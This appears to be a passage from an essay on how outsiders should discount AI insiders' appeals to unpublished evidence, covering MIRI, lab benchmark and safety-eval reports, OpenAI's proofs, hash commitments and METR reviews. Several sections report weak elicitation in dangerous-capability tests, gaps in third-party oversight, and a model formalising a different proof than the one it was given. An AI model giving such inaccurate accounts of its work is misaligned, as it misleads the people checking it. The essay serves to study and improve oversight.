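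Suppose every quality from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Let t be the threshold above which holders publish, and let c be what a holder loses by publishing, measured on the same scale as quality. A holder at the threshold gets t − c by publishing. If he stays silent, outsiders credit him with the average quality of everyone between 0 and t, which is t ÷ 2. He does equally well either way, so t − c = t ÷ 2, which gives t = 2c. As long as c is below 0.5, holders publish anything better than 2c, and what they withhold has an average quality of c.

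If publishing reduces a holder's payoff by 0.1, holders publish all evidence with a quality above 0.2. Only a fifth of them stay silent, and their evidence has an average quality of 0.1. Outsiders would rightly judge silent holders nearly as harshly as outsiders do in Grossman and Milgrom's models.

If publishing subtracts 0.4 from what holders gain, they publish only evidence with a quality above 0.8. The other four-fifths stay silent, and their evidence has an average quality of 0.4, not far below the 0.5 that outsiders would have assumed before noticing the silence. Someone whose evidence has a quality of 0.75 gets 0.35 by publishing and 0.4 by staying silent, so he stays silent even though his evidence is good. If publishing subtracts 0.5 or more, nobody publishes, and outsiders can infer nothing from silence.

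The same silence can be damning or nearly meaningless, depending on how much time or risk speaking would have involved. Soares would have needed perhaps ten minutes to explain to the reviewer why the modular approach had failed. Revealing a search for a replacement for gradient descent could have much worse consequences, if MIRI was right about the danger.

The decision not to publish also affects the earlier calculation, because the professor's figures of 0.6 and 0.3 have to describe an insider who makes the claim without publishing. If publishing is easy, most insiders with a good test would have published it, so an insider who is right is less likely to say only "we've tested this." Suppose this lowers the 0.6 to 0.2 and leaves the 0.3 unchanged. The likelihood ratio is then two-thirds, and the professor's belief should fall from 30% to 22%. An appeal to unpublished work can therefore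 be evidence against the claim it is meant to support, but only when the insider could easily have published.

### Three weaknesses in the model

In Verrecchia's model, outsiders know the disclosure cost, but in disputes about AI they usually have to rely on what the insider tells them, and the insider gains by claiming a high cost. An insider whose real cost is 0.1 would like outsiders to think it is 0.4, because they would then value what he is withholding at 0.4.

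Suppose that half of all holders would lose 0.1 by publishing and half would lose 0.4, and that outsiders cannot tell which is which. By the same method as before, silence then has a value of about 0.29. The first group publishes only above 0.39, and the second only above 0.69. The first group gets nearly three times as much for silence as it would if outsiders could tell the groups apart, at the expense of the second group, which would have got 0.4 if it could have proved its loss. An honest insider with a dangerous secret is therefore believed less because others pretend to have one, and should welcome anything that lets outsiders tell the difference.

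MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy before any particular critic had asked for any particular result, and it accepted losses in recruitment and feedback that someone who was bluffing would have preferred to avoid. This makes it more likely that MIRI sincerely believed publishing was dangerous, but not that it had judged the danger correctly. A fundraiser who first mentions a secret when a donor asks for results provides no such evidence of sincerity. A lab's claim that publishing would hurt it commercially is easier to believe, because its rivals would use its methods. A reader can also check whether the lab is equally secretive about results that flatter it.

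The holder's loss from publishing may also rise with the value of the insight. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) models firms for which a larger information advantage over outsiders comes with a higher cost of disclosure. In a simple version, a holder who publishes loses a fixed share of the evidence's quality. If the share is less than half, everyone with anything to show ends up publishing, and outsiders can again infer that anyone silent has nothing to show. If the share is more than half, the holders of the weakest evidence stay silent, those with slightly stronger evidence then do better by staying silent too, and so on up to the strongest. Nobody publishes, so outsiders' estimate stays at 0.5.

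The most favourable reading of MIRI is that it kept its best ideas private because they might have been its most dangerous ones. If so, outsiders should not rate the ideas lower for being unpublished, but they still have no reason to rate them higher. MIRI also kept harmless ideas private by default, and a dangerous idea may have no bearing on what the critic said.

A fundraiser's claim that his best work is the work he most needs to keep private gives a donor no reason to rate him above or below the average applicant. The donor should give only if he would have given to an average applicant with the same staff and budget. For a lab, as with Anthropic's redactions, the argument justifies withholding methods much better than it justifies withholding conclusions.

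Finally, the holder may not care much what outsiders believe. The model assumes he publishes to win their good opinion. If he cares only a quarter as much as the model assumes, a cost of 0.1 affects his decision as much as a cost of 0.4 would. He will then keep quiet about anything below 0.8, and his silence implies an average of 0.4 instead of 0.1. If he cares less than a fifth as much, he will publish nothing, however good his work is.

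By its own account, MIRI depended less on outside opinion by 2018, so outsiders could infer little from its failure to impress them. That excuse doesn't apply when MIRI asks for money, because a fundraiser cares about the donor's opinion more than almost anything else. If he cares twice as much as the model assumes, a cost of 0.1 counts as only 0.05, and his silence implies an average of 0.05. Rival explanations for silence, like those of Larks, the donor who stopped giving to MIRI, therefore have most force during fundraising. A donor can be right to refuse money over unpublished work that should barely change an academic's opinion.

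Labs care a good deal about what customers and investors think, and much less about what a professor on a forum thinks. A lab wants people to think its models are capable and safe, so it has most reason to hide results that show a model is weak or dangerous. If it says that a model passed a private safety test but won't show the test, the worst case is that the model did badly. If an employee says that the model failed, that claim, if true, would explain the lab's refusal to publish.

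The employee usually can't publish the result even if he wants to. In the model, the person who wants to be believed also decides what to release. That may be true of a small institute, but it is seldom true of someone arguing on a forum, so the professor should infer very little from the missing paper. He can still draw conclusions if the employee leaves out something he was free to say, such as whether he had seen the results himself.

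### A procedure for discounting

An outsider who meets an appeal to unpublished work can make these estimates in a few minutes. The numbers will be rough, but writing them down makes it harder to give a friend's word a likelihood ratio of 10 and a stranger's a ratio of 1 without noticing.

1. State the exact claim in dispute, and write down how probable it seems on the public evidence alone.
2. Find out what the insider saw. If he is relaying a colleague's result, treat the colleague as the witness and the insider as a messenger who may have garbled it.
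3. Estimate how likely an insider in his position would be to make this claim without publishing if it were true, and how likely if it were false. Divide the one by the other. Without a good track record to point to, a ratio much above 2 or 3 needs a reason that would convince somebody who does not know him.
4. Ask what it would have cost to publish the part that bears on the dispute, who would have borne the cost, and whether the insider was free to decide. If a harmless paragraph would have done and he could have written it, lower the ratio, below 1 if necessary. If the cost was plausibly high or the decision was not his, leave the ratio alone.
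5. Count everyone who saw the same material and shares the same assumptions as little more than one witness. Ask whether anyone who saw it disagreed.
6. Multiply the odds from the first step by the ratio, and keep a note of both. If the evidence ever comes out, go back to the original odds and use the evidence in place of the insider's word.

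## How past claims fared when the evidence came out

Outsiders can judge an insider's track record only by the claims whose evidence later became public. Two of MIRI's claims held up. Yudkowsky did have the decision theory he mentioned in 2008, and logical induction impressed an outside expert once it was published. Both claims were about work already done. But MIRI's largest private undertaking was a research programme, and calling a research programme promising is a forecast about work not yet done.

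### MIRI's private research programme

MIRI began the programme in 2017, and in November 2018 Soares told readers that its progress was encouraging. In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the search for an alternative to gradient descent, the part he had been most excited about, had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

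Soares didn't know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI had also lost hope in the project partly because the work was going too slowly to finish before somebody built AGI, which could have happened even if the theory was sound. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope in the theory. A few stayed to try to rescue the project, and others moved to different work or left.

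Outsiders learned that MIRI's research had failed, but MIRI did not show it to them. This matters because Soares's possible explanations for the failure have different implications for the secrecy policy. If the theory was flawed, an outside critic might have found the flaw in 2018 and saved MIRI two years. If the problem was too hard, publishing would have made little difference.

The admission is to MIRI's credit. Larks, the donor who stopped giving in 2018, had worried about charlatans and self-deceived researchers, who could have gone on reporting steady progress. MIRI gave up the claim while it still depended on donations, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year. It held no formal fundraiser that winter and said it would make its case to donors when its plans were more solid. A donor in 2018 would have been right to trust MIRI's honesty but disappointed if they had relied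 on its optimism. Larks had not predicted failure, and his complaint about disclosure would have been just as fair if the programme had succeeded.

The failure is a poor test of MIRI's private arguments about risk. MIRI wrote that becoming more pessimistic about its own research had not made it less pessimistic about everyone else's. This is consistent, though some critics will find it convenient, because the failure of one approach does not make the others work. The failure may be slight evidence that alignment is hard, although the project would also have failed if MIRI had done it badly. A critic can reasonably conclude that Soares and Yudkowsky were once too hopeful about research that only they and their colleagues could see, and be more sceptical the next time they express such hope. Whether advanced AI will be dangerous is a separate question, which has to be judged from arguments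 or from the behaviour of AI systems. In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, partly because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. That change shows how seriously its leaders took their conclusion, but it gives outsiders no new way to check it.

### Benchmark scores

A lab's benchmark scores are much easier to check than a research programme, because anyone with access to the model can rerun the test. Epoch AI did this for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It took eight models released between 2023 and 2025, each the best-performing one it had tested from a different developer, and compared their published scores with its own.

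| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Epoch divided each difference by the standard error of Epoch's own measurement, which was between 2 and 3.2 points. The result had to be about 2 or more to be significant, and for Llama 4 Maverick it was 2.8 ÷ 2.8, or 1. With this comparison, Epoch would therefore miss a 3-point exaggeration by a lab and could reliably detect only much larger ones.

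Most of the published scores were slightly higher than Epoch's. Mistral had not published a score for its model, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company endorsed. The other seven developers reported 1.1 points more than Epoch on average, about as large as the uncertainty in that average. The published scores may be slightly inflated, but they show no sign that any lab invented its results. Epoch warned that one test and one model per lab might not be typical, and that its method would not reveal systematic errors in its own testing.

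These developers also knew that outsiders could repeat the test. An employee who says "we've tested this internally" doesn't face that check, so Epoch's figures give less reason to trust him than to trust his company's official announcements.

In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024), Chan argued that specific claims about benchmark performance are "almost always correct" but that the headlines based on them often aren't. For example, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model with the scores OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 a year earlier. OpenAI had since improved GPT-4, and the newer version beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks on which Chan could compare them. Chan did not think Anthropic had acted unreasonably, and from using the models he thought Opus was probably slightly better.

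OpenAI announced GPT-4o with a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. GPT-4o had reasoned step by step, but the rival models on the same chart had answered directly. When tested the same way as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI said in the caption that GPT-4o had reasoned step by step, but did not make clear that the others hadn't.

The gap can be much larger than a point and a half. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as it works. The foundation uses the 62.7% score for comparisons with other models. If an OpenAI employee had privately told a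 critic that Astra could solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-3, the claim would have been true, but the critic would have needed to know about the harness to understand it.

### Test results and safety conclusions

Labs also test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) examined the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish on these tests. He complained that the companies usually don't explain why the results show that a model is safe, though models often appear to do well on the tests. He did not accuse the companies of making up results.

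OpenAI gave its model o3 four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on the first and matched or clearly outperformed human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models could not yet give novices meaningful help with known biological threats but were close to doing so. It did not say how it reached this conclusion or what score would have changed it. Google DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them to human performance. Its results on hacking were low enough to suggest that its models were safe in that respect, though it gave no threshold for these either.

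Stein-Perlman also argued that companies underestimate their models through poor elicitation, which means not trying hard enough to get a model to do its best. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, but METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the success rate on one group of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. They still found that the model was not dangerous, but Meta's tests had given no good reason to think so. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on AI research tasks, based on one attempt at each, and later corrected it to about 0.72 by allowing several attempts.

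Stein-Perlman called these examples cherry-picked, since too little is public for a systematic analysis. They don't show how often companies make such errors, but the errors favor the companies, since a low score on these tests makes a model look safe. Epoch's comparison covers only a test on which companies want high scores.

Chan gives an example in which the statistics mattered more than the elicitation. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon. Experts did better with GPT-4 at all five stages, and students did better at three. OpenAI treated the stages as separate tests. Running more tests makes it more likely that one will appear significant by chance, so OpenAI applied a standard correction that made its threshold for significance five times stricter. It then reported no significant effect. Chan argued that the stages were parts of one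 task and that the combined result for experts was significant. Readers can assess this dispute only because the results for each stage are public.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time under these equations. The question is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the answer.

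On 8 September 2026 OpenAI told reporters on a press call that an unreleased model had found such a breakdown. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not yet published the proof, and that Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who worked on closely related problems, had not seen it. People had to take the result on trust for a short time, until OpenAI released *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) with a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

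The published result was narrower than some of the headlines. The Clay Mathematics Institute states the Navier-Stokes problem in four versions, two in which flows always stay smooth and two in which they can break down. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI proved the two breakdown versions, for a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth outside force. This is enough to settle the official problem, but it leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. On 11 September the institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its process for judging such claims was "deliberately unhurried".

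A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that OpenAI's written proof and its Lean proof differed. They illustrated how this can happen with a much simpler theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. Astra returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem was true and the computer check was sound, but the check did not verify the proof they had submitted.

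In OpenAI's case, one difference is in a lemma about undoing a certain kind of differentiation, which the mathematicians call N. Write ‖F‖ₙ for the largest size that a function F or any of its derivatives up to order n can reach. The two versions are then:

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄ (written proof)

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅ (Lean proof)

C and K are constants that depend on m but not on F. The Lean bound is weaker because it uses one more derivative of F. If F is a rapid wave that grows a hundredfold each time it is differentiated, the right-hand side of the Lean bound is a hundred times larger, ignoring the constants. The two proofs also sum different infinite series. Elsewhere, a bound on the effect of pressure has a different form and a different proof in each version, so mathematicians can't easily compare the two.

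Bastounis and colleagues accepted that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They did not claim that the written proof was wrong, but it could still contain errors and needs ordinary peer review. Because both versions of the lemma were public, they could ask Astra to compare them, and it found the extra derivative in under four minutes.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen, who led the work, thought the Lean code did contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs. There is therefore good reason to believe OpenAI's claim that the flow can break down, provided the statement at the top of the Lean file matches the Clay Institute's problem. Mathematicians still need to work through the written proof to understand why it breaks down.

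At the start of December, people had not yet verified OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution with the same confidence as a newer proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had written the newer proof in Lean with the help of Claude and released it on 20 November. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. OpenAI does not intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize, and nobody could win it soon anyway, because the Clay Institute requires a solution to appear in a peer-reviewed journal and then survive two years of scrutiny, as ERR's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid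 ei taha mitte keegi* explains.

Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced on 20 November that a fluid can break down without any outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. If their result is correct, OpenAI's conclusion would be true even if its written proof were faulty. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) noted five days later that Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet released a numerical certificate that their proof depends on.

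### The rest of OpenAI's mathematics

In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved several open mathematics problems, but the solutions were already in the published literature. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the main critic to document the mistake was Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about problems posed by Paul Erdős. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points. This time outside mathematicians confirmed the proof, including Bloom, whose earlier criticism of OpenAI made his confirmation especially credible.

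On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger batch of 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, and warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Monitor.hr's *Napokon računalo koje* reports that OpenAI, after the criticism of its Navier–Stokes announcement, prepared solutions to 372 open problems with independent experts and posted them. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many have survived outside checking. Until then, the manuscripts with Lean proofs deserve much more confidence than the others, though it is still worth checking that the Lean code proves the theorem in the manuscript.

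OpenAI was more secretive about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics and is the subject of another Millennium Prize Problem. On 26 October it said that a model had proved the first half of the problem, which is to show that the theory is mathematically sound. It withheld the 1,147-page written proof while a committee of five outside physicists examined the work. The committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November and published about a million lines of Lean. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported two days later that it had still not shared the written proof, gave no reason for this, and said "we do not claim to fully understand" the proof. Outsiders had only a claim for two weeks, and then got evidence that it was true but not the explanation that most mathematicians wanted.

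### Two cases from other fields

In 2012, Glenn Begley, who had led cancer research at the biotechnology company Amgen, and Lee Ellis used the company's private results to criticise academics. *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* reported that Amgen's scientists had tried to confirm 53 landmark studies and had succeeded with only 6, or 11%. It did not name the studies. Amgen had signed confidentiality agreements with some of the original researchers, so secrecy protected researchers whose work Amgen could not confirm as well as the company. But biologists who doubted the figure could not repeat Amgen's experiments or check whether its scientists had done them properly.

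Amgen has never published the list. In 2021, Timothy Errington and colleagues reported the closest thing to a check, a public attempt to repeat experiments from other prominent cancer papers. They completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. The typical effect was 85% smaller than in the original work, and fewer than half of the effects held up on most of the team's criteria. These results support Begley and Ellis's general complaint that many important findings in cancer biology are unreliable, but they can't confirm the 11% figure, because Errington and colleagues chose different papers and measured success differently. A biologist who had dismissed the complaint in 2012 because the evidence was private would have been wrong about the field, though right that nobody could check the figure.

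The classified evidence for the X-ray laser turned out to be weaker than its supporters had claimed. In the 1980s physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory were trying to build a laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, that might destroy missiles in flight. Supporters of missile defence cited classified tests of the laser against critics, most of whom were not allowed to see the results. The journalist William Broad recounts in *Teller's War* (1992) that the physicist Edward Teller told the president's science adviser in December 1983 that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's weapons work, thought this was far too optimistic and drafted a letter correcting it, but the director would not let him send it. Other weapons scientists later found that the measuring instruments had made the beam look brighter than it was. The government gave up on the laser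 in 1992 without having built a weapon.

Woodruff had seen the same evidence as Teller and disagreed with him, but his objections did not become public until 1987. For years critics heard only from insiders who believed in the laser.

### The claims that never came out

Counting cases like these would give a very poor estimate of how often private claims turn out to be true, because claims that became public are not a fair sample of all private claims.

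Suppose insiders make 100 private claims, of which 60 are true and 40 are false. If they later publish the evidence for half of the true claims and a tenth of the false ones, outsiders will see 30 successes and 4 failures. The success rate will look like 88% when it is really 60%. If instead most of the true claims stay secret because they are dangerous or commercially valuable, so that only 6 come out, while journalists and disgruntled employees expose 20 of the false ones, outsiders will see a success rate of 23% for the same 100 claims.

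Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth in AI. Even if outsiders knew that there had been 100 claims, and had seen 30 succeed and 4 fail, the real success rate could be anything from 30% to 96%, because the other 66 could all be false or all be true. In practice they don't know the total either, because insiders make many such claims in conversation and nobody writes them down.

The evidence in each of the cases above came out for a particular reason. Epoch could test only models it had access to. The X-ray laser is well known partly because Woodruff's complaints became public, and a similar project without such complaints might still have a good reputation. MIRI announced the failure of its main private programme, but it also warned readers in 2020 that its public work was generally unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

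The selection is less of a problem for one person's record than for a whole field's. A critic who has argued with the same lab employee for five years can list every private claim the employee made to him, including those nobody has been able to check. If the employee has made twelve private claims, and the evidence on three has come out and confirmed them, the critic should take into account that the other nine are unchecked before treating the employee as always right.

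A single announcement can involve both claims that outsiders can check and claims that they can't. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's Codex for nearly a year while working on problems close to Navier–Stokes, and their sessions contained drafts of their work. After OpenAI announced its proof, Buckmaster said he had asked the company whether its model had trained on those sessions and had not got an answer. The Pioneer reports that OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but that the company couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Anyone can download and run the Lean code, but only OpenAI has the records that would show what its model learned from. The record of past private claims will therefore include the proof as one that held up, but omit the company's account of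 its training data.

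## How a claim can be checked without being published

OpenAI could answer much of Buckmaster's question about its training data without releasing any of it. It could let someone whom both sides trust search the records and report what they found. Insiders have several options like this between publishing everything and asking people to take their word for it. Some take a minute and others need lawyers and secure computers, and they prove quite different things.

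### Saying how much is hidden

The easiest option is to disclose part of the case. The commenter on Taylor's essay suggested stating what share of a forecast rests on secret reasons, but two probabilities would be more useful to a critic, one based only on public evidence and one based on everything the insider knows.

Suppose the lab employee says he would give the training method a 40% chance of failing if he had read only published work, but gives it 80% now that he has seen the hidden tests. His odds have risen from 0.67 to 4, so he is giving the tests a likelihood ratio of 6. The professor, who started at 30%, would reach 72% if he accepted that ratio in full. He will probably discount it, but he knows how much weight the employee gives the tests, and he can dispute the 40% in public. If the employee's two figures were 75% and 80%, the hidden tests would hardly matter, and the two could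 continue their argument without them.

Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, gave related advice in "Reasoning Transparency", his 2017 guide for Open Philanthropy. He asked writers to say how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it, such as a careful reading of several studies or a vague impression from talking to experts. An employee who followed this advice might write that he saw the results himself, that the method failed in 9 of 12 runs, and that he can't share the prompts.

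Someone who is bluffing can invent these figures, and an honest employee may misjudge what he would have believed without the tests. But inventing a specific claim is riskier than inventing a vague one, because a colleague who knows there were only three runs can contradict it.

### Fixing a claim in advance

In 1610 Galileo sent Johannes Kepler a jumble of 37 letters. Later that year Galileo unscrambled them into a Latin sentence meaning "I have observed the highest planet to be triple," referring to Saturn. The anagram let him keep the observation from his rivals and later prove that he had already made it. But he was wrong about Saturn, because he had seen its rings through a poor telescope and mistaken them for two companions.

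Kepler rearranged the letters of Galileo's anagram into a greeting to the twin children of Mars, and concluded that Galileo had found two Martian moons. An anagram is therefore a weak commitment, because its letters can form several sentences and a dishonest sender could wait to see which one came true.

A cryptographic commitment removes this freedom by using a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the text produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the text, or to find two texts that share a string. An insider would use it as follows:

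1. Write out the claim in full, including what would count against it.
2. Add a salt, which is a long string of random characters.
3. Run the text and the salt through the hash function.
4. Publish the resulting hash somewhere that other people record the date.
5. Later, release the text and the salt, so that anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the hashes.

The salt stops people from guessing the text from its hash. If the text says only in how many of ten runs a method failed, there are 11 possible versions, and a critic could hash them all to see which one matches. With a salt of 128 random bits, the critic would have to try each version with about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different salts.

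When the insider opens the commitment, outsiders learn that the text existed when he published the hash. They don't learn whether it is true, as Galileo's anagram shows, or how many other commitments he made. Someone could publish ten hashes, each for a forecast that AGI will arrive in a different year, and open only the one that came true. An honest insider should therefore say how many commitments he has made and promise to open all of them by a fixed date.

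Commitments would have helped in some earlier disputes. If Yudkowsky had published a hash of his notes in January 2008, readers of his 2009 summary could have seen how much of his decision theory he already had when he first mentioned it.

### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic published commitments of this kind for unpatched software flaws. On 7 April 2026 it announced that its model Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, over 99% of them still unpatched. Publishing the details would have helped attackers. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes the standard practice in computer security for this problem, coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the developers privately, gives them time to fix it, and then publishes the details.

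In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published hashes for flaws and attack programs that they mentioned but could not describe, including attacks on web browsers and a way past a phone's lock screen. They promised to replace each hash with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August. They acknowledged that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents, writing that the files "could be empty".

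These hashes did not satisfy everyone. In June the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic refused to release details and "just says 'trust us'". Schneier knows what a hash can prove, but he could not use one to judge how serious the flaws were until the text behind it was released.

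There seems to be no public count of how many of the April commitments Anthropic has opened. The company has since started a much larger ledger, which held 7,349 hashes on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). By then, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to software maintainers and knew of patches for 629. The ledger page gives no total for opened commitments either. It lists about 95 public entries from the main international catalogue of software flaws, out of 230 that the catalogue's administrators had issued for Anthropic's findings. At an earlier date, VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, found 202 fixed findings in the ledger when Anthropic's headline figure was 421. These figures are rough substitutes for a count, but they suggest that Anthropic had opened only a few per cent of its commitments.

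Anthropic finds flaws much faster than volunteers can fix them, so the delay need not mean bad faith. But publishing a hash doesn't force anyone to reveal what was hashed. About three weeks after the ledger appeared, Patrick Garrity wrote in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that it showed 27 fixed flaws, while ten others had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit and were still hidden. He also noted that the disclosure policy allows extensions and lets Anthropic change its deadlines in unusual circumstances.

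Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger, so outsiders can see how many claims it has made. But the ledger has two gaps. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date it computed the hash, so outsiders can rely only on the date of the first public copy of the ledger that contains the hash. And Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that when the company withdraws a finding before revealing it, the entry shows only the hash and the date. Outsiders can count these withdrawals but can't tell whether a finding was withdrawn because it was a duplicate or a mistake.

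This method suits software flaws unusually well because once Anthropic opens a commitment, a programmer can run the attack and see whether it works. Revealing a ten-year-old argument about AGI would show what someone had thought, but people would still have to argue about whether he was right.

### Letting a reviewer see the evidence

In an attestation, a third party who has seen the private material states publicly whether it supports the claim. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best-documented examples in AI.

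The first review, in October 2025, covered a report arguing that Anthropic's models posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. METR (2025) saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic also gave METR a draft review by its internal critics, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. The report and METR's review both went through several revisions as a result. The revisions probably improved the report, but readers of the final version can't see which claims METR persuaded Anthropic to drop.

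In early 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again saw the unredacted text and an internal review, and METR (2026) says that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about specific passages. The unredacted text contained five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version. METR (2026) concluded that the report generally represented its evidence clearly but that its reasoning was weak in multiple places. METR also assessed the redactions, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were good.

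Readers of such a review learn that someone outside the company has compared the public text with the full version. METR also tries to mark which of its conclusions rest on private evidence, so readers know which ones they can check for themselves. It can also disagree with the company publicly, as it did in May when it found Anthropic's case on automated research inadequate. METR published both its original review and an updated one that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make, with an appendix on the differences.

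But Anthropic decided what METR could see, and METR was judging Anthropic's own argument. A reviewer who starts from the company's argument may find its weak steps and still miss a danger the argument doesn't cover.

Companies had even more control in a pilot that METR ran with several of them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a participant that had not yet approved the use of its private information could leave without any public notice. If one of five companies left because its results were embarrassing, readers would see four companies with acceptable results and not know that a fifth had taken part. Participants could also redact or anonymise their private information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements,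 under which it had to submit certain reports for companies' approval, but said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### Three tiers of evidence

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes making such reviews routine at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The rules would cover papers that use evidence to argue that a powerful model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. Papers that only report a benchmark score would be exempt.

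Authors would list every such claim and assign it to one of three tiers. In the public tier, they release the prompts, code and scoring rules, and the claim gets ordinary scientific standing. The controlled tier is for material that would create a significant risk if published. Authors show it to a confidential panel and publish a summary with reasons for the redactions, which gives the claim strong but qualified support. Some material, such as a working test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon, is too dangerous to show even to a panel. Claims that rest on it go in the restricted tier, where authors may mention them as background but can't use them to argue that a model is safe to release.

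Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a hypothetical paper that uses all three. It reports that a model's refusals rose from 71% to 94% on a public set of dangerous requests, which anyone can check. It also claims that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts, which the panel would examine. It adds that 90 days of monitoring showed no increase in incidents, but its authors won't show anyone the records, so this counts only as context.

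Each claim would come with a note on which version of the model was tested, in what setting, with which safeguards running, and how uncertain the result is. A lab employee could post most of this on a forum without revealing anything confidential, and readers would have learned from it about the harness behind Astra's near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score.

The paper answers five objections. One is that dangerous material can't be released. The paper replies that confidential review doesn't require release, and cites medical ethics boards and classified peer review as precedents. Another is that a model may behave differently in use than it did in the test. The paper replies that its statement of test conditions would make the difference traceable but wouldn't remove it.

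Two other objections are about whether companies would take part. Labs can publish on their own websites, and stricter rules might drive them there. Vishwarupe and colleagues respond that labs want the prestige of peer review, and that if a lab won't show a claim even to a confidential panel, "that is information about the claim". The first response is only partly convincing, because most of the appeals in this dispute appear in forum replies, blog posts and company reports, which a conference has no power over. The second is right when the panel is secure and inexpensive to use, but a lab may have good reason not to show a working weapons test to a panel of seven outsiders.

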